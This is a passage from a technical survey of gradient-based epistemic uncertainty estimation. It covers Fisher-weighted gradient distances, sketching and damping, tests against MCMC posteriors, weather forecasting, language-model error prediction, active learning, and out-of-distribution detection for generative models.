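SCOD finds the top eigenvectors without forming the training matrix. It chooses two random matrices Ω and Ψ with T rows in total, then accumulates F_trueΩᵀ and ΨF_true in one pass over the training data. It orders the multiplications so that no intermediate result is a p × p matrix. A standard algorithm then recovers approximate eigenvalues and eigenvectors from this sketch. Sharma and colleagues recommend T = 6k + 4, following earlier theory. The guarantee that the score is never too low assumes exact eigenvectors, so it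 does not strictly apply to the sketched ones.

The paper's largest example is a network with 11.2 million parameters and two outputs, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway from camera images. For 30,000 training images, the exact factors of the training matrix would take up 2.7 terabytes. A sketch with T = 46 takes up about 2 gigabytes, and the k = 7 eigenvectors kept from it take up 0.3 gigabytes. Processing the training images took less than 30 minutes. A query took 18 milliseconds, compared with 2 for an ordinary prediction and 31 for an ensemble of five networks. A K-FAC baseline took 107 milliseconds because it repeatedly sampled new weights, which is unnecessary with the closed formula for the distance.

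For a network with a billion parameters, the same sketch would take up 184 gigabytes while SCOD builds it. Analysing only the last layers reduces the memory needed, and Sharma and colleagues found that it often improved detection as well. The exact method also needs one backward pass for each output, which is impractical for a language model that chooses between 100,000 tokens. Sharma and colleagues suggest sampling outputs from the model instead.

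Sketched Lanczos methods reduce the storage further. The Lanczos algorithm finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix from its products with vectors, and a random projection then compresses each eigenvector from p numbers to a much smaller number m. The same projection compresses the query's gradient, so storing k eigenvectors takes only km numbers. For a given accuracy, m has to grow only with the logarithm of p. But the score is a difference between two terms, which can magnify errors. If 99 percent of a gradient's squared length lies in the top k directions, a 1 percent error in the second term is about as large as the remainder the score is meant to measure.

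### When damping hides the curvature

When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of F, the damped distance ranks queries by the squared gradient norm ‖g‖², which can be computed without F or the training data.

Several findings suggest that language models are already close to this limit at the usual damping. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, approximate the damped inverse of the Hessian by the first terms of a series:

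(H + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − H/λ + H²/λ² − …)

They justify this by the Hessian's low rank, but the series converges only if λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which low rank does not guarantee. For example, if a Hessian has rank 1 and its nonzero eigenvalue is 4, then for λ = 1 the series in that eigenvector's direction is 1 − 4 + 16 − …, which diverges, while the correct value is 0.2.

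Their experiments are stronger evidence than this derivation. According to Grünefeld and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that damping overwhelms the Hessian in language models, so the damped inverse is effectively proportional to the identity. Grünefeld and colleagues also cite Kwon and colleagues (2023), who observed the same effect with LiSSA, an iterative method for solving (H + λI)u = g. On a 13-billion-parameter model, LiSSA gave the same results on every task as ignoring the Hessian. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the model's size. Another possible cause is that LiSSA stopped too early. It starts from g and adds corrections, so after too few steps its answer is still nearly proportional to g in directions with small eigenvalues.

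Grünefeld and colleagues argue that the identity is a good approximation because most eigenvalues of F are close to zero in large networks, so λ dominates in most directions. But typical gradients lie mostly in the few directions with large eigenvalues, because each eigenvalue of F is the mean squared length of the training gradients along its eigenvector.

For example, suppose F has 100 eigenvalues of 100 and 9,900 of 0.001, and λ is 0.1. Damping dominates in 99 percent of the directions, but the other 1 percent contain 99.9 percent of the average squared length of the training gradients. The average damped distance of the training examples is about 198. A query whose gradient has the same average squared length, but lies entirely outside those 100 directions, has a distance of about 99,000. The plain norm is the same for both. With λ = 10,000, the damped distances are also nearly the same,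 at 0.99 for the training average and 1.00 for the query. Whether the damped distance distinguishes such a query therefore depends on how λ compares with the largest eigenvalues, not on how many small ones there are.

Evidence from influence functions is mixed. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that LiSSA worked well after some tuning and that damped influence functions still gave meaningful results. Researchers still use EK-FAC on language models, as in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, although this does not show that it beats the identity. However, Grünefeld and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a method without curvature matched or exceeded EK-FAC on models with 7 billion parameters and ran 20 times faster. Influence functions multiply the gradients of two different examples, while the distance uses the same gradient twice, so a simplification that works for one may not work for the other.

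### When the training data are unavailable

Outsiders cannot compute F for most large language models because they don't have the training data. They can build a matrix from other text, but Grünefeld and colleagues show that this can be worse than using the identity matrix.

They trained a small network with 1,185 parameters on classification problems with symmetrical boundaries, and computed separate empirical Fisher matrices from the top and bottom halves of the training data. Each matrix gave low uncertainty in the half it came from and high uncertainty in the other. On a problem with concentric rings, the average uncertainty in the top half was 0.05 times that in the bottom half with the top-half matrix, and 19 times with the bottom-half matrix. When the identity matrix replaced the Fisher matrix, the ratio was 1.06.

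They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories, and used the gradients of its last layer to calculate the distance. The reference matrix came from posts on four broad topics. The table shows the average uncertainty for each topic relative to this reference, scaled so that each row averages about 1. It also shows the rank correlation with the reference over all test posts.

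| Matrix | Science | Computers | Recreation | Politics and religion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of all four topics | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.984 |
| Identity | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.979 |
| Computer posts only | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 1.88 | 0.928 |

The identity matrix ranked posts almost as well as the matrix built from the representative sample, and better than one built from computer posts alone, which made computer posts look far too typical. Adding topics did not reliably fix this. Only 3 of the 10 matrices built from two or three topics gave distances that varied less between topics than those from the identity matrix.

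The setup somewhat favours the identity. The last layer has 15,380 parameters, but each matrix came from only 200 posts and the reference from the pooled samples, so damping alone determined the result in most directions. The experiment also weakens the claim that damping hides the curvature, because the choice of posts would not have mattered if damping had overwhelmed these matrices.

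## Tests against reference posteriors and observed errors

If the gradient distance measures epistemic uncertainty, it should be large for the queries whose predictions vary most between parameter settings that fit the training data well. For a small model, researchers can sample many such settings and calculate this variance almost exactly. For a large model this takes too long, so they usually compare the distance with the model's errors on new data. Errors are a less exact target because they also contain aleatoric noise.

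### Comparison with sampled posteriors

Grünefeld and colleagues preferred a direct comparison over OOD detection because a model can be certain about an input far from its training data. Take a two-class classifier with a single parameter w = 1, which converts wx into a probability p. The gradient of p with respect to w is p(1 − p)x, which is 0.21 at x = 2 but only about 0.0005 at x = 10. The input x = 10 may lie far outside the training data, but if all plausible values of w are close to 1, they all assign it to the same class with near certainty. A low uncertainty score here would count as a failure in an OOD benchmark, although it correctly measures uncertainty about p.

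Their reference value is the variance of the prediction over parameter settings sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move step by step through parameter space and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They compared this variance with two estimates: the squared gradient norm ‖g‖², which treats all parameters as equally uncertain, and the Laplace form gᵀH⁻¹g. In the table, the Pearson correlation measures how closely an estimate and the reference follow a straight line, and the rank correlation (Spearman's) measures only how well they agree on the order of the inputs.

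| Problem | ‖g‖², Pearson | ‖g‖², rank | gᵀH⁻¹g, Pearson | gᵀH⁻¹g, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Several classes, clusters | 0.86 | 0.97 | – | – |
| Several classes, spirals | 0.76 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Several classes, rings | 0.88 | 0.97 | – | – |
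| Regression, linear | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

In the XOR problem, opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. On the two-class rings, the Pearson correlation is high but the rank correlation is low. A few large values can dominate a Pearson correlation, so the norm probably identifies the most uncertain region but ranks the other inputs poorly.

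In the two-class problems, the Hessian makes almost no difference, and the two estimates have rank correlations of at least 0.98 with each other. Grünefeld and colleagues attribute this to the function that converts scores into probabilities. Both estimates contain the factor p²(1 − p)², which is about 640 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, and a shared factor that varies this much can hide differences between the matrices. The matrix may therefore still matter for the gradient of the score, which lacks this factor. Correlating p²(1 − p)² alone with the reference would be a useful control, because this factor requires no gradient.

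Regression has no such factor, and curvature matters there. The nonlinear problem used a network with 97 parameters, and the eigenvalues of its Hessian, H, ranged from 1 to 14,648. The data therefore determine some directions far more tightly than others, and the norm does not account for this. Including H raised the rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.97. The linear model has two parameters, its eigenvalues differ only by a factor of 3.2, and both estimates work well. These results are good evidence for weighting the gradient by a matrix, in this case H. The empirical Fisher would do as well only where it resembles H, which requires residuals about as large as the model assumes.

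An estimate can rank inputs fairly well even if the posterior behind it is wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues also used the Gaussian posterior from the Laplace approximation to calculate the average of p(1 − p), the aleatoric part of the variance. Its Pearson correlation with the MCMC value was only 0.08 on XOR and 0.19 on the two-class rings, compared with 0.76 and 0.95 for p(1 − p) evaluated at the trained parameters. The Gaussian evidently described these posteriors poorly, but the variance formula derived from it still ranked inputs slightly better than the norm did.

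MCMC samples the posterior under the prior and noise model that the researchers assume. If these assumptions are wrong, an estimate can match the reference closely and still be wrong about how far off the predictions are. The correlations also don't depend on scale, so estimates that were all a hundred times too small would score just as well.

Schmitt and colleagues ran a similar but smaller test on a quantity without an explicit formula. They modelled five 1 kg masses connected by six springs and estimated the variance of the system's eigenvalues, which indicate how stable the structure is. An iterative algorithm computes the eigenvalues, so they obtained the gradients by applying the implicit function theorem to the equation that the eigenvalues satisfy. The variances were reasonable. But they assumed a variance of 0.01 for each mass and stiffness instead of estimating it from data, so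 the test covers the linear approximation but not F⁻¹/N.

### The effect of model size

A large network's posterior is impossible to sample reliably, so it matters whether the results on small models carry over. Grünefeld and colleagues expect the norm to become more accurate as models grow, because damping or the prior then dominates in most directions. They tested this with MCMC on the rings problem, using models with up to about a million parameters. For larger models, they used a problem with four clusters and 4,000 training examples, and replaced MCMC with mean-field variational inference (VI), which fits a Gaussian posterior with no correlations between parameters. The table gives correlations between ‖g‖² and each reference for some of the models.

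| Parameters | MCMC, Pearson | MCMC, rank | VI, Pearson | VI, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.97 | – | – |
| 132 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 1,284 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 17,412 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 266,244 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 1,065,012 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 67 million | – | – | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Grünefeld and colleagues describe the MCMC results as a U-shaped curve. In the smallest model, the posterior has a similar spread in all directions. At intermediate sizes, the spread differs between directions, which the norm does not account for, so the correlation falls. It recovers once the parameters outnumber the training examples, because the data then determine only a small share of the directions.

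The Pearson correlations fit this description better than the rank correlations, which rise to 0.82 at 4,612 parameters and then fall to 0.66 at 17,412. The paper also calls the trend "monotonically improving", but the Pearson correlation with VI falls from 0.79 to 0.70 between 266,244 and 67 million parameters.

The rank correlations with VI stay at or above 0.96, but VI is a weak test because it ignores correlations between parameters and so can't reveal the error in an estimate that also ignores them. When parameters far outnumber examples, VI probably also leaves most variances close to the prior's. If the prior is the same for every parameter, the reference is then close to the identity by construction. The language models in the same paper are far larger than the models in either set of tests, with between one and ten billion parameters or somewhat more.

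### Dropping the Fisher matrix

The isotropy assumption, that every direction in parameter space is equally uncertain, replaces the posterior covariance Σ with the identity matrix. Grünefeld and colleagues defend it mainly against the alternative of estimating the variances Σ̂_ii from other text when the training data are unavailable. Both options ignore the off-diagonal entries of Σ and so share the error this causes. The remaining errors are

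Other text: Σ_i g_i²(Σ_ii − Σ̂_ii)

Identity: Σ_i g_i²(Σ_ii − 1)

A parameter that the substitute text uses heavily gets a small variance, whether or not the training data determined it well, so the error depends on which text is chosen. The identity matrix does not depend on that choice, and Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that "ignorance may be preferable to bias."

Suppose parameter A belongs to a feature that is common in the training data and parameter B to a rare one, and the substitute text has the opposite frequencies.

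| Source of the variances | Query that depends on A | Query that depends on B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.01 | 1 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 |
| Substitute text | 1 | 0.01 |

Using the identity removes the difference between the queries, while using the substitute text reverses it. A substitute with roughly the same frequencies as the training data would preserve the difference, so the argument depends on how badly the available text matches that data. The identity's error also varies between queries, because Σ_ii still depends on the training data. In the example it is 0.99 for one query and zero for the other.

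The experiments support the argument with some qualifications. In the test that built matrices from the top or bottom half of the training data, the results favoured the identity matrix less on the XOR problem than on the rings. On XOR, the average uncertainty in the top half was 1.45 times that in the bottom half with the identity, 0.62 times with the top-half matrix and 4.39 times with the bottom-half matrix. The identity therefore gave only slightly more even uncertainty across the two halves than the top-half matrix did.

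On the newsgroup posts, the identity matrix had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the reference, while matrices from a single topic had correlations between 0.920 and 0.962. The identity matrix did better even though the reference pooled the samples behind the single-topic matrices, which should have favored them. But 0.920 is also high for a matrix that gives wrong estimates for whole topics. Much of the agreement probably comes from the classifier's confidence, which affects all these estimates. The Pearson correlation shows a clearer difference between the identity matrix (0.889) and the representative sample (0.940).

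The newsgroup test also covers only the last layer. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) give theoretical and experimental evidence that a last-layer Laplace approximation is insufficient for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. They instead estimate the Fisher information from a random subset of all the parameters, and report that the resulting variance filters out implausible synthetic time series better than other methods.

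Even if the norm ranks uncertainty well, it no longer measures distance from the training data. For the line fitted to points at t = 8 and t = 12, the exact gradient distance is 26 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 10. The squared norm, 1 + t², does not depend on where the training points are. It is 1 at t = 0 and 101 at t = 10, so it gives t = 0 as the more typical input, even though t = 0 is far outside the data.

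In a neural network, the training data affect the norm indirectly, because the gradient depends on the trained parameters. Grünefeld and colleagues cite theory that stochastic gradient descent tends to reduce the squared norms of the training examples' loss gradients. Inputs similar to the training data may then have small gradients too. The formula does not guarantee this, so it needs testing for each kind of model. Their more modest interpretation of the norm, as a measure of how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the parameters, does not depend on this tendency.

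### Errors of a weather model

Schmitt and colleagues kept the Fisher matrix, in diagonal form, and tested the distance on GraphCast, a neural network for global weather forecasting. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, and feeding its output back in extends the forecast to ten days. They trained a reduced version with half the layers and a grid spacing of 4 degrees instead of 0.25, along with a convolutional network for comparison. The training data covered 1979 to 2013.

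The tests used 126 quantities of interest for each network, 252 in total, at six capital cities. These included rainfall and the cube of the wind speed (a stand-in for wind-turbine power) one to five days ahead. Others were the average rainfall and the highest temperature over areas of different sizes five days ahead. The networks were not trained directly on any of these quantities. Each method was tuned on data from 2014 to 2017 and tested on about 6,000 cases per quantity from 2018 to 2021.

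Since the true epistemic variance is unknown here, Schmitt and colleagues used three criteria based on the forecast errors:

- The correlation between the absolute error and the predicted standard deviation.
- How quickly the average error falls when one removes the cases with the highest predicted variance first. They call this AUC, but it isn't the AUROC.
- The likelihood of the observed values under a distribution centred on the forecast, with variance α + βv. Here v is the predicted epistemic variance, and α and β are constants fitted to the tuning years.

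The paper compares the gradient distance with two common methods. One trains an ensemble of ten networks from different starting points and uses the variance of their predictions. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network ten times, randomly switching off different units each time. On average, the ensembles performed best, but the gradient distance gave similar results with the least computation. The version with learned layer factors did better than the plain distance. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) cites the paper as evidence that such estimators work on networks with millions of parameters, even with a crude diagonal approximation.

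The comparison with dropout is weaker for GraphCast than for the convolutional network, because GraphCast was trained without dropout, which Schmitt and colleagues switched on only for the test. They also tuned the damping separately for every quantity, so the best setting may sometimes have made the measure close to the plain norm, which they did not include in the comparison. The experiment therefore supports the procedure as a whole but does not show how much F contributes.

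Even a perfect estimate of the variance cannot predict individual errors closely. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in half of the cases and 2 in the other half. The correct standard deviations then have a correlation of only 0.39 with the absolute errors. It therefore makes sense to compare methods with an ensemble on the same cases, as Schmitt and colleagues do, instead of judging a correlation by its absolute size.

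A method can also predict errors without measuring epistemic uncertainty. The gradient of w³, the cube of the wind speed w, is 3w² times the gradient of w. This factor is four times as large at 10 metres per second as at 5. An error in w, whatever its cause, also changes w³ by about 3w² times as much. The predicted standard deviation and the error would therefore be correlated even if the uncertainty about w were the same everywhere. Unstable weather has a similar effect, because small differences in the parameters or in the measured starting conditions can grow over the 20 steps of a five-day forecast.

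These confounders matter little for identifying which forecasts to distrust, because a large error is a problem whatever its source. They matter more for deciding what data to collect, since more data would reduce only the epistemic part. The results also provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the weather of 2018 to 2021 was probably similar in most respects to that of the 35 training years.

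### Wrong answers from language models

Grünefeld and colleagues also tested whether the gradient norm can predict when a language model answers a question incorrectly. They used four open models released in 2023 and 2024 (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4) and two sets of questions: TriviaQA, which covers facts such as the title of Michael Jackson's autobiography, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. They used another language model to check whether each answer had the same meaning as a reference answer.

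The epistemic score is the squared norm of the gradient of the answer's mean token probability. The aleatoric score is the mean of p(1 − p) over the tokens and requires no gradient. One baseline, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true. The entropy baselines measure how much ten sampled answers vary, and semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning. For each score, Grünefeld and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer is correct. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models.

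| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Plain entropy | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Epistemic and aleatoric | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The epistemic score alone was close to chance on both datasets. Adding it to the aleatoric score raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA by 0.027, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.054, and made no significant difference on TriviaQA. Most of the combined score's performance therefore comes from the output probabilities. The gradient method's advantage is its speed. It took at most 0.15 seconds per answer, while the baselines took 3 to 11 seconds.

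The averages don't show how widely the results varied between models. On TruthfulQA, the epistemic score reached 0.63 for Phi-4 but only 0.51 for Llama 2. On TriviaQA the order reversed, with 0.42 for Phi-4 and 0.60 for Llama 2. When Grünefeld and colleagues fitted the logistic regression to three models and tested it on the fourth, the epistemic score averaged 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. Dividing by the squared length of the parameter vector, to correct for differences in scale, did not help. Anyone using the score would therefore have to calibrate it for each model on answers already known to be right or wrong.

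A model can have little parameter uncertainty and still give a false answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training documents give the wrong date for an event, and a model with one parameter learns how often each date appears. It gives the wrong date a probability of 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.0095. With ten documents in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be about 0.095, so adding documents of this kind reduces the uncertainty without correcting the error. The likelihood measures how well a model predicts its training text, so epistemic uncertainty in this sense is uncertainty about what the text would contain.

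Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the scores work better on TruthfulQA because popular and truthful answers conflict there, so different plausible parameter settings favour different answers. But conflicting training text does not by itself create epistemic uncertainty. If the 1,000 documents were split equally between two answers, the model would learn a probability of 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.016. The formulas would classify nearly all the uncertainty about the answer as aleatoric, which fits the aleatoric score's higher average on TruthfulQA.

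Other researchers are more optimistic about detecting false answers through uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that language models tend to produce plausible falsehoods when they are uncertain, and it treats predictive uncertainty as a natural basis for detecting them. Predictive uncertainty includes the aleatoric part, however, so this view is compatible with a weak epistemic score. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates the epistemic part using draft models. It links hallucinations to a lack of reliable uncertainty estimates, an assumption that Grünefeld and colleagues question based on their TriviaQA results.

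Some evidence connects false answers with sensitivity. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the internal features of false answers lie closer to the model's decision boundaries than those of correct answers. It also cites earlier work by the same team in which false answers were more sensitive to noise in the intermediate layers. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's bias parameters, so sensitivity to such noise is related to sensitivity to parameter changes. This suggests that some false answers are sensitive to small changes, even if confidently memorised ones are not.

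Reducing the gradient to a single number may also discard useful information. *Grad Detect* (2026) classifies answers using the loss gradients of each layer, and reports an improvement of 3 to 8 percentage points over confidence-based methods at detecting hallucinations. A classifier can give each layer a different weight, whereas the squared norm adds the layers up equally. The near-chance result on TriviaQA is therefore evidence against the norm as a detector of factual errors, but not against gradients in general. It also doesn't test the gradient distance, because the norm leaves out F.

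### Choosing examples to label

Fisher information had an earlier practical test in active learning, where a model's developers choose which unlabelled examples to pay someone to label. *Gone Fishing* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2021) introduced BAIT, a method that looks for the set S that minimises tr[(Σ_{x∈S} F_x)⁻¹ Σ_{x∈U} F_x], where F_x is the true Fisher of one input and U is the pool of unlabelled examples. In linear regression, this trace is proportional to the total distance of the pool from the chosen examples, so the best example to label may not be the most distant one. Suppose 99 of 100 inputs in the pool depend only on parameter A and one depends only on B, and the labelled data contain ten examples of A and one of B. The B input is ten times as far away as each A input (1 versus 0.1), but labelling another B example lowers the total by only 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, while labelling another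 A example lowers it by 99 × (1/10 − 1/11) = 0.9. BAIT uses only the network's last layer and adds examples one at a time until it has twice as many as it needs, then removes half. On image and tabular datasets, it consistently matched or beat the best competing method. In a test with a linear classifier on randomly projected images of digits, a version without the sum over the pool was no better than the other methods, so the advantage there came from taking account of which inputs are common.

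## Out-of-distribution tests on generative models

For generative models, whose loss gradients need no label, researchers turned to gradients because the more obvious score, the likelihood, failed badly.

### High likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Generative models often give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than images like those they were trained on, even though training raises the likelihood of the training images. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed this in 2019 with models including Glow, which converts images into Gaussian noise through invertible steps and therefore has an exact density. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Glow gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10.

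*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) cites averages from that work of 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The difference is about 3,300 bits per image, since each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Dauncey and colleagues reproduced the effect and found it in diffusion models too. The order of the datasets by likelihood depended surprisingly little on which one the model was trained on.

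A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it can assign house numbers high likelihoods. This is possible because the likelihood is a density, meaning a probability per unit of volume. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that all the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset fit into a set of simple images with a volume below 10⁻¹¹⁶, where the space of all possible images of that size has volume 1. If a model gave this set a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, it would in practice never generate a digit, but the average density in the set would be at least 10⁶⁶ times that of a uniform distribution. Simple images occupy little volume, and likelihoods correlate strongly with how well an image compresses.

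Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Their typicality test computes

|−log p_θ(x) − Ĥ|

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training set, and uses held-out images to set the threshold. For a batch, the first term is an average over its images. The test can catch an all-black image, which had the highest density of any input they tried on a model of clothing photographs, although the model never generated one.

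The typicality test is only a partial remedy. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when the typical likelihoods of the foreign data fall inside the model's own typical range. It can even do worse than chance. If ordinary log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 3 around their mean and foreign ones have a standard deviation of 1 around the same mean, the foreign images are usually closer to the mean, and the AUROC is about 0.20. A similar effect may explain why Dauncey and colleagues found that the test, on a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.37 against CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

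### Changing how the data are encoded

The likelihood also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If an invertible function T recodes each input x as t = T(x), the density changes by the factor by which T stretches volume near x:

log p_θ(t) = log p_θ(x) − log |det ∂T/∂x|

The last term depends on the input but not on the parameters, so differentiating with respect to θ removes it, and the loss gradient is the same in both encodings. This is Dauncey and colleagues' entire proof. The gradient distance is also the same in both encodings, because F is computed from the same gradients.

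Recoding the data with an invertible function can change which of two points has the higher density, but it doesn't change the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters. For example, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 has a density of 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.242 at x = −1, so the first point looks more typical. If we recode each number as t = eˣ, the first density stays at 0.399 and the second rises to 0.658, so the second point now looks more typical. The gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is 0 at the first point and −1 at the second in both encodings.

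Dauncey and colleagues recoded image pixels from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. This changed the likelihoods of the first 20 CIFAR-10 test images by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. The likelihoods of two images can therefore shift relative to each other by 1.58 bits per dimension, more than the average gap of 1.07 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The proof concerns a single distribution under two encodings. A network trained from scratch on recoded images could learn a different distribution, and its gradients would then differ too. The encoding also cannot fully explain why the likelihood fails. PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and recoding a discrete value does not change its probability. Yet Bergamin and colleagues found that the likelihood of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only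 0.16 against SVHN.

### Three ways to score the gradient

Three groups independently built detectors that approximate Rao's score statistic, which for a single image is the gradient distance with the true Fisher.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, wanted to replace detectors trained on artificial outliers (perturbed training images), because such detectors fail on some datasets. They derived the gradient distance as an approximation of how much refitting the model to an image would raise the image's likelihood. They computed the distance separately for selected layers, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature within each layer. They then normalised the distances, set negative values to zero and took the largest, so an unusually large distance in one layer is enough to flag an image.

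Bergamin and colleagues instead compute one distance for the whole model, with a diagonal F and damping of 10⁻⁸. Dauncey and colleagues object that this damping can erase the information from layers whose entries in F are much smaller than 10⁻⁸.

To combine this distance with the typicality test, Bergamin and colleagues convert both into p-values and add the logarithms:

X² = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the two tests are independent, X² follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom for ordinary images. For example, p-values of 0.1 and 0.02 give X² = 12.4 and a combined p-value of 0.014. The two scores had a correlation of −0.014 on the held-out clothing images, so treating them as independent seems reasonable there.

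Dauncey and colleagues use the crudest approximation of F, a single constant for each layer. They chose it after finding that gradient lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a few layers dominate the norm of the whole gradient. For each layer j they compute the squared length f_j of that layer's gradient. They then fit a Gaussian to log f_j over held-out images, with mean m_j and standard deviation s_j. Apart from a constant, the score of a query is

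Σ_j (log f_j − m_j)² / (2s_j²)

The constant for each layer does not need to be estimated, because multiplying f_j by a constant shifts log f_j and m_j by the same amount.

This score is half of a squared Mahalanobis distance, but it compares the gradient norms of each layer instead of the gradients themselves. Glow has 1,353 layers, so each image becomes a point with 1,353 coordinates. The direction of the gradient within a layer does not affect the score. Neighbouring layers have strongly correlated norms, but the covariance matrix is diagonal and ignores these correlations, so the score partly counts the same evidence several times.

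The score also marks an input as atypical when its gradient is unusually short. If log f_j has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, values of 0.5 and 3.5 both add 4.5 to the score. The ordinary gradient distance would rate the input with the shorter gradient as more typical. The layer-wise score would also flag the all-zero input from the earlier Gaussian example, because its gradient is zero and the logarithm of the norm is minus infinity.

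### Weighted and unweighted gradients

Bergamin and colleagues also tested the plain gradient norm, so their experiments show what F contributes. The table gives AUROCs for single images, and "weighted" means the distance with a diagonal F. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model that represents each image by a smaller set of hidden variables. RMSProp, like Adam, is an optimiser.

| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against SVHN: norm | Weighted | Trained on SVHN, tested against CIFAR-10: norm | Weighted |
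|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Glow (Adam) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

With models trained on CIFAR-10, the norm does better than the weighted distance. But for PixelCNN++ and the VAE, this success looks partly accidental. An AUROC of 0.10 means that house numbers have the longer gradients in 90 percent of comparisons, even when the model was trained on them. Like the likelihood, the norm then ranks the two datasets the same way whichever one the model was trained on. Weighting by F corrects this, even when using only the diagonal entries of F.

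The second pairing is easy, however, since the likelihood alone reaches an AUROC of at least 0.98 there. On the harder first pairing, Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal approximation is too poor for models with so many parameters. They also tried raising the entries of F to the power 0.75, which brings the matrix closer to the identity. For one PixelCNN++ this lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.69, although the identity itself gives 0.79, so the AUROC does not rise steadily as the matrix approaches the identity.

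The weighted distance was more reliable when combined with the typicality test. The combination beat both of its components on six of ten models, and on the other four it was at most 0.052 below the better component. Five of the models were trained on clothing and tested against digits, and five were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN.

### All pairings of five datasets

Most earlier studies tested only a few pairs of datasets, which makes it easy to pick favourable ones. Dauncey and colleagues trained models on each of five datasets and tested each model against the other four. They used SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-10, and added GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and ImageNet32, a large and varied collection of photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They tested single images and batches of five from the same dataset, and compared their layer-wise score with their own implementation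 of the typicality test. The table shows averages over the 20 pairings.

| Model and batch size | Typicality, mean AUROC | Layer-wise gradients, mean AUROC | Pairings where gradients did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, single images | 0.726 | 0.852 | 17 of 20 |
| Glow, batches of five | 0.845 | 0.969 | 15 of 20 |
| Diffusion, single images | 0.704 | 0.726 | 10 of 20 |
| Diffusion, batches of five | 0.813 | 0.879 | 11 of 20 |

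Gradients have a clear advantage on Glow and only a slight one on diffusion models. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers, 1,353 against 276 in their diffusion model, and hence more norms to compare. The averages also hide large differences between pairings. These are some of the results for single images:

| Model | Trained on | Tested against | Typicality | Layer-wise gradients |
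|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | GTSRB | SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 |
| Glow | ImageNet32 | GTSRB | 0.555 | 0.997 |
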